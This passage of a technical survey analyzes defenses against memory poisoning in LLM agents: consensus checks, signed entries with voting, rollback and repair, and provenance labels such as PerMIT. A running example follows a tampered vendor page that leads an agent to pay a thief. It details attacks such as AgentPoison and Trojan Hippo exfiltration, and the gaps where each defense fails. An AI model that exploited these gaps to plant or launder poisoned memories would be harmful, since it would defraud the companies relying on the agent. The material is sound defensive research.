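A-MemGuard checks an agent's retrieved memories for consensus. For each memory, the model writes out the reasoning that would lead from the request to an action, and the software drops any memory whose reasoning differs too much from the rest. It saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson", which the agent consults before it acts. Wei and colleagues tested this against AgentPoison on a medical-records agent. Retrieval of planted entries fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but the whole attack still succeeded between 6% and 36% of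 the time, depending on the model and the search method. The abstract claims a reduction of over 95%, which fits the retrieval results better than the final outcome. In one configuration, accuracy on ordinary requests also fell from 83% to 71%.

Retrieving more memories strengthened the consensus. When Wei and colleagues raised the number from two to eight, the success rate of the whole attack dropped from 42% to 4%. The consensus check works only if most of the retrieved memories are good. In Karamchandani and colleagues' attack on patient records, forged notes became the majority, and the attack succeeded in every trial despite A-MemGuard. With only one memory, there is nothing to compare, so *MemForm* (2026), which adapted A-MemGuard to a different memory design, skips the check.

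### Sampling and voting in SMSR

Sharma's own defense, SMSR, has two parts. The first gives every entry a message authentication code that covers its text, session and time, and ignores entries without a valid code. The second is for attackers whose entries have valid codes because the agent's software wrote them. It handles each question as follows:

1. The search returns the m signed entries that match the question best.
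2. The software draws k of them at random, and the model answers from those alone. This happens n times, with a fresh draw from all m entries each time.
3. A judge, which is another call to a language model, marks each answer as correct, malicious or neither.
4. The software finds the most common mark and returns the first answer that received it.

If t of the m entries are bad, the chance that a draw contains none of them is

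p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The proof assumes the worst, which is that the model gives a malicious answer whenever a draw contains a bad entry. Malicious answers can then form a majority only if at least half of the draws contain one, and the probability of that is

δ = Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = ⌈n/2⌉ to n.

Sharma uses 20 candidates, 5 entries per draw and 5 draws. With one bad entry, p is 15/20, or 75%. The attacker needs the bad entry to turn up in three, four or five of the draws:

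δ = 10 (0.25)³ (0.75)² + 5 (0.25)⁴ (0.75) + (0.25)⁵ = 0.0879 + 0.0146 + 0.0010 ≈ 10.4%.

| Bad entries among the 20 | Draws without a bad entry | Draws with at least one | Bound after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 68.4% |

Voting helps only while most draws are clean. With three bad entries, a single draw would contain at least one 60% of the time, so voting makes the bound worse. Keeping the bound below 10% takes 21 candidates for one bad entry, 39 for two and 57 for three.

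The proof also doesn't match the procedure, because it is about a majority of the answers and the software returns the most common of three marks. With five draws, two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones if the judge marks the fifth as neither. If the attacker won such ties, two bad draws could be enough, and the worst case for one bad entry would be 36.7% instead of 10.4%. With seven draws, for which Sharma gives a bound of 7.1%, three malicious answers would beat two correct ones and two marked as neither, and the worst case would be 24.4%. An easy fix is for the software to return an answer only if more than half of the marks agree, and otherwise abstain.

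### What the defense achieved

Sharma wrote 15 questions about the policies of an invented company, such as its spending limits and how long it keeps personal data. Each question came with a correct answer and the false one the attacker wanted.

| Attack | Genuine entries in memory | Success without a defense | Success with SMSR | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries without a valid code | 10 | 93–100% | 0% | – |
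| One signed entry | 10 | 93% | 37.8% | 41.5% |
| Three signed entries | 10 | 93% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| One signed entry | 20 | – | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| Entry written by the agent after talking to the attacker | 20 | 65.3% | 5.3% | 10.4% |

The 0% in the first row is what authentication codes should achieve against an attacker without the key. The 8.0%, from 450 trials, depends on having 20 genuine entries to dilute the bad one. With only ten, the attack succeeded more than a third of the time, so a new agent is poorly protected. Sharma also recommends replacing the key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates all older memories. Unless the company signs the good ones again, each replacement leaves the agent as poorly protected as a new one.

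The attack in the last row is the most realistic, because the attacker only talked to the agent and never touched the database. Even without a defense, the agent resisted it in three of the 15 scenarios, where the false claim was implausible.

SMSR makes ten model calls per question instead of one. It also lowered the share of ordinary questions the agent answered correctly from 90% to 85%. Sharma ran 20 such trials in each of four configurations, so the drop is one question.

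The loss of accuracy could be much greater in a larger memory. The 85% figure comes from the memory with ten entries, where each draw contains half of them. With 20 candidates, a true fact that the agent noted only once turns up in a quarter of the draws, just as a single bad entry does, and it appears in a majority of them only 10.4% of the time. The agent would usually ignore a false bank account for a vendor, but it would also often fail to recall the real one if it had noted it only once. Sharma gives no accuracy figure for the 20-entry memory.

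Sharma also compared SMSR with a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which answers once with the memory and once without it, and keeps the second answer if the two disagree. With this simpler method, the attack succeeded in 3.8% of 450 trials, compared with 8.0% for SMSR. Sharma calls the two comparable because their confidence intervals overlap, but the overlap is very small (2.4% to 6.0% and 5.8% to 10.9%), and the simpler method probably did do better on these questions. But it offers no bound, and it would also discard good memories, since a model that has never seen a company's policies is likely to disagree with true memories of them too. The original A-MemGuard compares memories with one another, so the 3.8% is little evidence of how well it works.

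### How many entries are bad?

SMSR's advantage over such methods is its bound, but the bound holds only if the company knows how many of the candidate entries could be bad. Sharma suggests keeping that number down by limiting how much each user can write, rejecting near-duplicates and auditing the log.

Those limits apply to what an attacker writes, but an agent can create more bad entries on its own. In the purchasing example, one planted line had led to two bad entries, m7 and m9, by session 15. If both are among the 20 candidates when the employee asks about the invoice, the bound is 40.2%. If the agent tidies its notes again and produces a third, the bound rises to 68.4%. A near-duplicate check would probably keep both m7 and m9, because one is a page summary and the other is a payment rule.

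Lineage records could supply the missing number. If they are complete, the number of entries with an untrusted ancestor is an upper limit on the number poisoned by outside text. But a company with complete records can keep those entries from authorizing payments, as MemLineage does. The vote is then mainly a backup in case some labels are wrong.

The bound also applies to one question at a time. The software makes new draws for every question, so each one gives the attacker another chance. At 8.0% per question, the chance of at least one false answer in ten questions is

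1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

A company might accept that for questions about vacation rules. For invoices, the attacker needs to succeed only once.

### A judge that has to know the answer

The vote also depends on a judge that can recognize a malicious answer while the agent is working. In the experiments, Sharma wrote down the correct and malicious answers beforehand, but the purchasing company has no such list for the questions its employees will ask. If the judge could detect a false account number, the company would hardly need a vote, because the software could discard every malicious answer and return one of the others.

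Now suppose the judge can't tell and marks all five answers correct. "Correct" wins by five votes to none, and the software returns the first answer, which came from a single random draw. That draw includes a bad entry 25% of the time if one of the 20 candidates is bad, and 45% of the time if two are. The bounds of 10.4% and 40.2% no longer hold, because the formula doesn't account for the judge's mistakes.

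Sharma tested the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having a second Anthropic model mark 84 of the same answers, and the two agreed on 97.6% of them. Agreement between two models from one company is weak evidence that either would detect a false bank account without being given the real one. Sharma acknowledges that an attacker might learn to write claims the judge accepts, and suggests changing the judge and its instructions from time to time.

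Counting identical answers would avoid the need for a judge, but it worked badly. False answers tend to repeat one specific claim in similar words, while clean answers vary, especially when the model says in its own way that it doesn't know. A minority of false answers can therefore win. In one run of the 15 scenarios, the attacker succeeded in 93% when the software counted identical wording and in 13% when it counted the judge's marks on the same answers. (The second figure settled at 37.8% over 450 trials.)

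For payments, the software can count votes better by extracting the account number from each answer, comparing the numbers exactly, and paying only if more than half of the draws give the same one. The proof then works without a judge, as long as the limit on bad entries holds. But the vendor's real number may be in only one or two entries. Most votes would then end without a majority, and the agent would have to ask the employee which account to use.

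## Restoring a poisoned store

Suppose the vendor asks after session 20 why its invoice is still unpaid, and the company discovers that someone had tampered with the vendor's web page. The company knows which source was bad, but it still has to decide which memories to remove. Little research exists to guide that decision, and Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the lifecycle of an agent's stored state.

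### Three ways back

| Procedure | What the company loses | What the procedure may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a checkpoint from before session 12 | Every memory saved since then, good or bad | Poison that arrived before session 12 |
| Rebuild from vetted sources and discard derived entries | Every summary and lesson the agent ever wrote | False statements in the vetted sources |
| Remove m7 and everything descended from it | m9, including the valid 30-day rule | Entries whose link to m7 nobody recorded |

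Returning to a checkpoint requires only an old copy of the memory whose root matches one in the log, not lineage records. It certainly removes m7 and m9. But it would also remove m14, the employee's note from session 18, the only entry that contradicts the false number. The old copy may contain personal data that the company has since erased at someone's request. And if the agent had already read the tampered page in session 5, the checkpoint contains the same false account.

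Rebuilding loses the most information, but it doesn't require the company to know when the attack began. The company keeps the 1,000 documents in the corpus and perhaps some facts that employees stated directly. It has to delete everything the agent worked out for itself, such as which suppliers tend to deliver late.

Selective removal keeps the most entries but depends entirely on lineage. The trace should start from the web page rather than m7, because the agent may have saved other entries from that page in session 12. The 30-day rule is easy to replace because the policy behind it is still in the corpus.

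Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* compared such procedures on an agent that reads local files, using scripted behavior instead of a live language model. In one case, a malicious file left two things in memory: a note sending the agent to a restricted document, and a correct fact about reimbursement. Clearing the memory stopped the attack, as did two other methods that only delete, but the agent could not then answer any questions that depended on useful memories. Returning to a checkpoint and rerunning the later sessions also stopped the attack, and the agent got 75% of those questions right. Removing the descendants and rerunning only the affected writes did equally well with 9 model calls instead of 17. Doing nothing took 8 calls, so the selective repair apparently added about one call and the checkpoint repair about nine.

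The checkpoint did well here only because Uyar reran the later sessions. Otherwise, the company would lose whatever the agent had learned in those sessions. The selective method also had no advantage when the agent kept its memory as one rolling summary. It then always fell back on the checkpoint, presumably because each version of a summary builds on the one before. With a live 14-billion-parameter model and separate memory entries, the selective method stopped the attack and kept the useful facts in all six runs.

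### Withdrawing first and rebuilding afterwards

If m9 stays searchable during an hour-long repair, the agent can make another payment. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore withdraws every descendant from use before repairing any. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, and puts an entry back only if the entry and everything it was rebuilt from have passed a check.

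Rebuilding costs model calls, so the software chooses which entries are worth the effort. It solves

maximize Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ) xᵢ, subject to xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever rebuilding i requires a rebuilt j.

Here xᵢ is 1 if the software rebuilds entry i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the entry's value, cᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how much cost matters. The constraint stops the software from rebuilding an entry on top of one that is still withdrawn. With λ = 0.3, this method recovered 91% to 94% of the entries that rebuilding everything would have recovered, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

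Zhao and colleagues also tested six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti, by deleting, correcting or changing a source. Between 70% and 94% of the affected entries stayed usable. In MemoRepair the figure is zero, but this follows from the design and holds only if the provenance records are complete.

Many withdrawn entries are never restored. After a deletion, MemoRepair restored 22% of the candidates for rebuilding in one benchmark and 5% in the other. After a correction, which replaces the bad source, it restored 45% and 33%. The purchasing company should therefore get the right account number from the vendor before starting the repair, so that the agent can write a correct version of m9 instead of losing it.

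Some withdrawn entries were never wrong. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them false, and drew conclusions from them before anyone corrected the errors. Only about a quarter of the conclusions descended from a corrected fact needed repair. For example, a conclusion that requires either A or B still holds if A turns out to be false and B is true. But on questions where a wrong conclusion was present, the assistant answered 90.7% correctly, compared with 99.6% once Chae and colleagues had removed it.

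In another test, a language model recorded only the parents it classified as supporting each conclusion. In the longest chains, these records covered about half of the full lineage but led to 95% to 100% of the entries that needed repair. Random records of the same size led to about two thirds. Using the model's shorter records cut the number of rebuilt entries by 44% to 57%.

Relying on the shorter records alone is risky after an attack. Chae and colleagues tested ordinary errors in yes-or-no facts that were combined by known rules, but an attacker could word a page so that the model overlooks its influence. It's safer to withdraw everything in the full lineage, then use the shorter records to decide which entries to review first.

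Attackers can also exploit rollback, which Ding and colleagues list as a separate attack surface. A thief who convinced the company that m14 was the malicious entry could have it removed, along with everything built on it. Withdrawn entries should therefore stay in quarantine, where the company can recover them.

### A score for recovery

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, describes a common format for memory operations and tests how well it helps a company clean up a poisoned store. The score comes from PurgeBench, a benchmark that Munirathinam released separately the same year:

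RC = [2 · ER · UR / (ER + UR)] · RR.

ER is the share of the poison that a procedure removes, UR is the share of useful memory that it keeps, and RR measures how well the store resists the poison's return. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is low whenever either one is low. Clearing the whole memory has an ER of 1 and a UR of 0, so its harmonic mean is 0, the same as for doing nothing, whereas its ordinary average would be 0.5. A procedure that removes 80% of the poison and keeps 60% of the useful memory has a harmonic mean of 0.69. If its RR is 0.9, it scores 0.62.

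Munirathinam planted 30 poisoned entries of five classes (direct, laundered, dormant, procedural and entangled) and tried seven recovery procedures. Deleting every entry with an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64, and removed all the poison except the entangled class. A set of content detectors from OWASP scored 0.036 because they detect leaked secrets and the typical wording of injected instructions, not plausible false statements.

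The winning procedure reads only the source field, so the laundered entries in the test must still have been labeled with an untrusted source. m9 would have such a label only if the company's software had passed it on from m7. If m9's source field names only the purchasing agent, the procedure leaves m9 in place.

An entangled entry is a legitimate memory from a trusted source with a malicious instruction inside it. None of the automatic procedures could remove these entries without also destroying useful memory. m9 has the same structure because half of it is valid company policy. Munirathinam's recovery tool sends suspicious entries from trusted sources to a person for review. Munirathinam also suggests that future tools could remove only the malicious part, which in m9 would mean deleting the account number and keeping the 30-day rule.

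The test is small, and Munirathinam wrote both the benchmark and the system that performed best on it. Still, the large gap between 0.64 and 0.036 fits what other researchers have found about content filters. The tool can also preview a purge and restore what it deleted, which are both useful to companies.

### When the agent cleans its own memory

A user might ask the agent to tidy up its memory. MemSecBench (Chen et al.) tested this with one neutral request that didn't say which entry was bad, then compared the memory before and after.

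| Check, among successfully poisoned cases | Passed |
|---|---|
| The malicious content is gone or harmless | 86.3% |
| All the required harmless memories are still there | 62.5% |
| Both | 56.1% |

In about 30% of the cases, the agent removed the poison but also lost something it should have kept. Anyone who measured only removal would have counted those cases as successes.

Individual results varied widely around the averages, from 21% to 93% across the 24 configurations. Both extremes used the same memory system, A-MEM. With GPT-5.5 as the model, A-MEM passed both checks in 93% of cases in one agent program and 24% in the other. A company therefore has to test both repair and resistance to attack in its own setup.

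Deleting an entry isn't always the right repair either. Chen and colleagues give the example of a supplier's payment procedure that is valid until June 30. An agent saves the procedure without the expiry date and uses it on an invoice in July. The best repair would have been to add the date while the procedure was still valid.

### Repairs that depend on the type of record

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, treat agent memory like a database in which a new entry is only a draft until it passes a series of checks. Each entry also has a type and a list of the entries it came from. When someone retracts an entry, the software follows those links to all its descendants and repairs each according to its type:

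- It permanently revokes beliefs, such as the claim that an order qualifies for a refund.
- It quarantines summaries, user profiles, index entries and shared copies until the agent can rebuild them from sources that are still valid.
- If the agent has taken an action that it can reverse, the software records that the action needs compensating. If the action is irreversible, the software records it as a leaked effect.

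If the company retracted m7, MemTX would revoke m9, quarantine any supplier profile that included the account number, and list the payment from session 20 as a leaked effect.

Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight other methods on 90 invented cases, including 30 harmless ones so that a method couldn't score well by blocking everything. MemTX succeeded in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the language model, and ranked first with four of the five models. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, it scored 75.6%, while a rival that also removes descendants scored 77.8%. In a separate test with 24 refund requests, MemTX was the only method that never took an irreversible action based on a wrong value with any model. The rival that had roughly matched it on GPT-5.5 took such actions 25% of the time.

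On 56 harder cases, MemTX scored 88% to 93% with four of the models and 52% with the weakest. These cases somewhat favor MemTX, because Li and colleagues built each group around one of its components, so a method without that component was bound to fail there. The 90-case test gives a fairer measure of the repair step, as success fell by about 11 percentage points when they switched off the removal of descendants.

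### Rolling back and replaying

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing an agent's answer as well as its memory. The method starts from memories already diagnosed as faulty and follows recorded links to the claims, plans, tool calls and memories derived from them. It keeps any of these that also have support from elsewhere, then deletes the faulty memories and reruns only the affected steps that led to the final answer.

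They tested it with GPT-4o on 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support. To see whether a repair lasted, they repeated the user's last request in a fresh session with the repaired memory.

| Method | Correct after repair | Of those, wrong when repeated | Correct both times | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model choose the repairs | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
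| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| The same, but rerunning every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize the first column, where their method leads. The fourth column, which follows from the first two results, matters more to a company that will keep using the memory. On that measure, their method does slightly worse than letting a language model choose the repairs, though it needs fewer calls. Rerunning every step is clearly best and takes about four times as many calls, but 18 extra calls are a trivial expense for an agent that pays invoices.

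The relapses were concentrated in stale memories, which should have been deleted or updated earlier, and 78% of the repairs to these memories failed when repeated. Poisoned memories may be easier to repair permanently. In a second test, on 50 cases that contained only poison, the method fixed 68%, compared with 54% for the next best method, and 6% of the cases it fixed relapsed.

The check for independent support would nevertheless fail on m9. It keeps a derived memory if any one of its sources leads back to something trusted, even if that source doesn't support the whole entry. m9 comes partly from the company's payment policy, so if the company had diagnosed only m7 as faulty, the method would delete m7 and leave m9 active. In the main benchmark, 141 of the 143 derived memories that came up for review passed the check, and the method quarantined none. Chae and colleagues criticize the same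 rule because a conclusion that depends on two facts is unsound if either is false.

Replay, which reruns the step that produced a faulty memory to get a corrected one, can also bring the poison back. If the agent reran session 12 with the saved copy of the vendor's page, it could write m7 again, so the company has to block the page first.

A repair that holds up when one question is repeated may still fail on another. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, point out that one successful path is enough to prove an attack, but recovery has to cover every place where the bad influence could later become active. Their review of 683 papers found little evidence on repairing descendants or on what happens once a repaired agent starts learning again.

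### Derivations that nobody recorded

As Li and colleagues state, none of the selective methods repairs a derivation that nobody recorded. In one group of their test cases, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine methods, including MemTX, failed every case in this group with every model. GPT-5.5 copied the content without declaring its source, so the software had no link to check.

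People can break the lineage chain too. Suppose the agent mentions the new account number in an answer, and in session 19 an employee types it into a request for a list of vendor details. The agent saves the list and records only the trusted employee as its source. The software detects no gap in the lineage records, but removing m7 and its descendants leaves the false number in the list. Another agent that reads the purchasing agent's memory may also have saved a copy in a different store.

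Even without lineage, the company can look for such copies by searching all its stores for the false account number, which it now knows. This works much better than scanning for unknown poison, and it would find both m9 and the employee's list. The search would miss entries that say to use the vendor's new account but don't give the number. To catch them, the company can use its session logs to find every session in which m7 or m9 was in the prompt, and review whatever the agent saved there. If the logs don't show what was in the prompt, returning to the checkpoint is safer than selective removal, even though it loses more.

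### Effects outside the store

None of these procedures recovers the money. Wang and colleagues write that their rollback can't undo an irreversible effect outside the agent. When MemTX records that an action needs compensation, someone still has to carry it out. MemTX also labels each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, but a payment may be easy to cancel for an hour and impossible to cancel the next day. The company should therefore call its bank before it repairs the memory.

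Restoring the memory can cause new harm if the agent forgets what it has done. A checkpoint from before session 12 contains no record of the invoices the agent paid in sessions 12 to 20, so the agent might pay them again. Replay is riskier because rerunning a session with live tools would send its orders and emails again. Wang and colleagues allow a step with outside effects to run again only if the tool can be reset, is safe to call twice, or has a way to compensate for the first call.

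The usual way to make a payment safe to repeat is to give it a unique identifier, such as the vendor's name and the invoice number, and have the payment service refuse a second payment with the same one. The service has to keep its list of used identifiers outside the agent's memory, where a rollback can't erase it. This prevents the agent from paying again any invoice it already paid correctly. But the company still owes the vendor whose payment was stolen, and the service will refuse the genuine payment because its records show that invoice as paid. Someone with authority has to mark the first payment as fraudulent and approve the second.

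## When a store changed by earlier sessions can be certified as clean

On the evening after session 20, nobody knows yet that the vendor's web page was false, so repair has not begun. An auditor has to tell the company whether the purchasing agent's memory is clean, and that memory contains m9, the false payment instruction, with a valid signature. The answer depends on which of at least six claims the company means by "clean", and several of them can be true while m9 is in the memory.

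### Six meanings of "clean"

| Claim | Evidence | Whom or what to trust | Attack that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since a checkpoint | The current root or hash equals the checkpoint's | Whoever kept the checkpoint's root | Poison already in the checkpoint |
| Changed only by authorized writers | A valid signature on every write, and a complete log | The key holders and the log's witnesses | The agent saves a lie that it has read |
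| Free of unendorsed outside ancestry | Source labels, complete lineage and a record of endorsements | The software that labels sources and records parents, and everyone who endorses | A lie from a trusted source, or a careless endorsement |
| Passed by named detectors on a date | Signed results with versions, thresholds and the log root scanned | Whoever ran the scan | Text that the detectors don't recognize |
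| Bounded in its effect on answers | A procedure with a proof, and a limit on the number of bad entries | The limit, and any model that judges answers | More bad entries than the limit, or repeated attempts |
| True and harmless | A check of every statement against the world, and of every use | Everyone the checker consults | Facts that change, or true entries that do harm in combination |

A store that hasn't changed since its log root was recorded can still contain poisoned entries. The agent saved m9, which contains the thief's account number, at 8:42 a.m. on December 1, so the company's 9:00 a.m. log root already covers it. A certificate stating that nobody has altered the covered entries since 9:00 would be correct, even though m9 is one of them.

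Neither provenance nor a content filter can certify that an entry is true. Suppose an employee takes a phone call about a vendor's new account and types the number into the agent's memory. The text and its provenance record are the same whether the caller was the vendor or a thief. Better records make such cases rarer but can't eliminate them.

Certifying that a store is harmless is even harder, because harm depends on what the agent does later. A store can hold one vendor's real invoice and another vendor's real account number. Both records are accurate, and the company loses money only if the agent pays the invoice to that account.

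### The argument by induction

An auditor can't reread twenty sessions of work and judge every sentence. For the claim about outside ancestry, there is a shorter way. Call the memory at the start S₀ and the memory after n writes Sₙ, and let P(S) be this property: every entry in S that may supply payment details comes only from trusted sources or from text that an authorized person has endorsed. The auditor needs two facts:

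1. P(S₀) holds.
2. If P(S) holds and w is any permitted write, P also holds for the memory after w.

P(Sₙ) then holds for every n, whether the agent has run for twenty sessions or twenty thousand.

The auditor establishes the second fact by checking each kind of write. Saving an employee's own statement adds an entry from a trusted source. Saving a web page adds an entry labeled untrusted, which isn't allowed to supply payment details. A derived entry takes the worst label among its parents, so it is allowed to supply payment details only if all its parents are. An endorsement adds an approved copy of a text. Deleting an entry can't give any other entry more authority.

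Louck used the same method for a defense against memory poisoning. A program tried every possible operation from every state that satisfied the property, including states that no real run would reach, and no operation broke the property. The model had only three memory slots and at most two sessions. Louck extended the result to any size with a written argument in which no step depends on the number of slots or sessions.

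The memory's starting state matters as much as the writes. If the company installs its checks in session 16, m9 is already in the memory, and the agent can still pay the thief even if every later write follows the rules. The safe choices are to start with an empty memory, review each existing entry, or label all existing entries untrusted.

### Five conditions

The second fact also rests on five conditions about the software and the people who use it.

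**No write avoids the check.** The paper on PerMIT, a memory system described below, reports a failure of this kind in the Trojan Hippo benchmark. One of the benchmark's defenses is meant to block outgoing email once the agent has read untrusted text. The email search tool reported the untrusted text to one component, but the sending tool consulted another. With the model GLM-5, attacks succeeded in 4 of 40 cases, and in all four the log shows that the sending tool treated the session as trusted. (The logs don't establish that a stored memory caused those emails.) The policy was sound, but the software didn't apply it everywhere. An administrator's import script at the purchasing company could bypass the memory service in the same way.

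**Entries must not change after they are labeled.** Suppose an employee endorses an entry containing the 30-day payment rule, and the memory software later merges the account number from m7 into it. The endorsement now covers text that nobody approved. Signatures don't help, because the authorized software made the change and signed it. Every change therefore has to create a new entry with its own label. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) describes a similar weakness in coding agents, where a command or file may change after a person approves it but before it is executed.

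Labels follow the source, but they can get lost even without an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) describes ordinary summarizers and memory compressors that keep a claim that someone authorized an action but drop the note that it was unverified. Models that monitor agents had respected the "unverified" marker, but they approved more risky actions once it was gone. Telling the monitors to distrust unverified claims worked for some models, while others refused too much or kept approving risky actions. The paper recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim.

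**Recorded parents are complete.** If m7 is missing from the record for m9, the software will label m9 as trusted, and an auditor who checks only the records will find nothing wrong.

The argument assumes that endorsements are sound. If an employee approves the false account number without phoning the vendor, P still holds, because P requires only that an authorized person endorsed the text. The argument then certifies a thief's account number. If the company strengthens P to require a correct endorsement, software can no longer establish the second fact.

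A wrong approval also does more damage than a wrong rejection, because a rejection loses one useful memory, while an approved entry can come back in any later search. *MemGuard* (2026) expresses the risk at each search as ερ, where ε is the probability that the verifier accepts a harmful entry and ρ is the probability that the search then returns it. If ε is 5% and ρ is 10%, each search has a 1 in 200 chance of returning the harmful entry.

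### PerMIT

*PerMIT*, which Tanqiu Jiang and colleagues at AWS AI Labs published in October 2026, applies this kind of argument to a complete memory system. It has five labels.

| Label | What it covers | Can the agent read it? | Can it go into a payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Text that the user typed | Yes | Yes |
| U | Tool results, web pages, pasted text and summaries of them | No | Only after the user confirms it |
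| C | An exact copy of text that the user confirmed | Yes | Yes, if the user confirmed it for the payment tool |
| PC | The agent's own notes | Yes | Only after the user confirms it |
| CC | Text that enough other users confirmed | Yes | Yes, if they confirmed it for the payment tool |

The system uses two models. The protected agent plans the work and calls tools, but it never sees text labeled U. The quarantined reader can search that text but has no tools. Whether or not a search finds anything, the agent receives the same kind of handle, a reference that it can pass on but not open, so an attacker can't signal the agent through the success or failure of its searches.

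With PerMIT, the reader, not the purchasing agent, would have read the vendor's page in session 12 and written the summary m7, labeled U. Any later summary that combined m7 with the payment policy would also be labeled U. In session 20, the agent would ask for the vendor's account, receive a handle and pass it to the payment tool. A confirmation gate would then show the employee the exact number, the tool and the source. If the employee accepted, the system would make a new copy labeled C and leave the original unchanged.

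Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this system. One, *Action Integrity*, covers tools that can do harm, such as payments. It guarantees that every value that reaches such a tool is either something the user typed or something the user accepted, character for character, for that tool.

*Reasoning Integrity* compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that start from the same state as far as the agent can see, with the same typed input and the same random choices. The untrusted text may differ in any way. DT is the full record of what the system showed the user and what the user decided, and B is what the agent did. The theorem is

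DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

Untrusted text can therefore affect the agent only through what the system displayed. An attacker can still try to make the displayed text persuasive, but the attempt leaves a record.

A computer has checked both proofs in the proof language Lean, for one user and runs of any length. The check doesn't cover the community system, its probability bounds or the full handling of batched approvals. It also applies only to a model of the software, so it wouldn't cover a product with a bug like the one in the email defense.

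### What the proofs assume

Both theorems assume that labels depend only on the source, that nobody can alter a stored entry, and that the gate displays exactly the text sent to the tool. Action Integrity also assumes that users accept a value only if they intend that exact value for that tool. Reasoning Integrity doesn't need this assumption, because it concerns what can influence the agent, not whether the influence is good.

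A company may want to use a language model as the approver. Jiang and colleagues warn that "An LLM verifier can violate this assumption", and the theorem doesn't establish how often that happens. A hurried employee can violate it too. In either case, the theorem is still correct but no longer applies to what the company is doing.

Another gap is that the proof of Reasoning Integrity treats typed text as independent of anything the attacker does, although people retype what they read on a screen. If the system displays the false account number and an employee types it into a request, the number becomes T, and the agent can pay that account without a confirmation.

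A confirmation in PerMIT covers a value and a tool, but not the vendor, the invoice or the date. Once an employee has confirmed an account number for the payment tool, the agent can use that number to pay any other vendor's invoice. Louck's design ties each approval to one action, including the amount, and lets the agent use the approval only once. That is a better rule for payments, although it means asking employees for approval more often.

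### Confirmation by a community

PerMIT lets users share confirmed entries. In the tested setup, an entry gets the label CC after ten different users have confirmed it for the same tool. A single valid rejection freezes the entry's progress and sends it to a panel of up to 31 members, who are the next users who need the entry and haven't judged it before. Twenty acceptances clear the entry, and twelve rejections remove it.

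Suppose honest reviewers each catch a poisoned entry with probability q, and the attacker controls two accounts, one of which can sit on the panel. The attacker then has to fool either eight honest reviewers in a row or at least 19 of 30 honest panel members. The chance that one attempt succeeds is at most

(1 − q)⁸ + Σ C(30, h) (1 − q)ʰ q³⁰⁻ʰ, summed from h = 19 to 30.

With q = 0.6, the first term is 0.07% and the second is 0.83%, which gives the paper's ceiling of 0.896%. Nearly all of the risk comes from the panel, so requiring more than ten confirmations would barely reduce it.

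The ceiling is very sensitive to q. If reviewers catch only 30% of poisoned entries, the same formula gives about 90%. A q of 0.6 is plausible for an entry that tells the agent to email customer files to a stranger, but optimistic for a wrong account number that no reviewer has compared with the vendor's records. Vendor payments are also a poor fit because few companies have ten people who each need to confirm the same account.

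### How PerMIT performed

In Trojan Hippo, the attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, which the agent stores. When the user later raises a sensitive topic, the instructions tell the agent to send the user's message to the attacker. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded up to 80% of the time with the four main models. With PerMIT and a language model at the gate, no attacks succeeded on those four models or on three others.

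This result reflects the isolation more than the judgment of the models at the gate. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the verifier with a gate that accepted everything, attacks succeeded 0% of the time with two of the main models and 10% with the other two. Most attacks therefore failed before a verifier's decision could matter. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who refines the wording against the verifiers, which they list as an open question.

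The verifiers rejected between 3% and 34% of harmless requests, depending on the models. When Kimi-K2.5 was paired with a small Qwen verifier, the main score for useful work fell from 90 to 50.

In a second test, up to 90 agents built a shared store of advice about telecom support. The researchers submitted 12 malicious entries, and none reached the label CC. The filtered advice raised the average score of new agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.65 to 0.80. Unfiltered advice raised it to 0.88 and also did better with the other two models. The unfiltered store held more entries, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the filter also removed useful knowledge.

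### What the auditor can certify after session 20

The purchasing company doesn't use PerMIT. In this example, the company's memory started empty and now holds 212 entries, all signed and logged. The table shows what the auditor can certify depending on whether the company has also recorded every entry's parents since session 1.

| Claim | Without lineage | With lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since December 1 | No for the memory, which has new entries; yes for release 14 of the corpus | The same |
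| Changed only by authorized writers | Yes, including m9 | Yes, including m9 |
| Free of unendorsed outside ancestry | No | Yes for 182 entries; no for the other 30, including m7 and m9 |
| Passed by named detectors | Yes, and m9 probably passes | The same |
| Bounded in its effect on answers | No, because nobody knows how many entries are bad | Only for a given question and voting procedure |
| True and harmless | No | No |

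In this invented count, 170 entries have no outside ancestor, 12 have an outside ancestor and a valid endorsement, and 30 have an outside ancestor but no valid endorsement. Most of those 30 are probably accurate notes about delivery times and prices. The auditor can keep all of them away from payments without knowing which ones are false.

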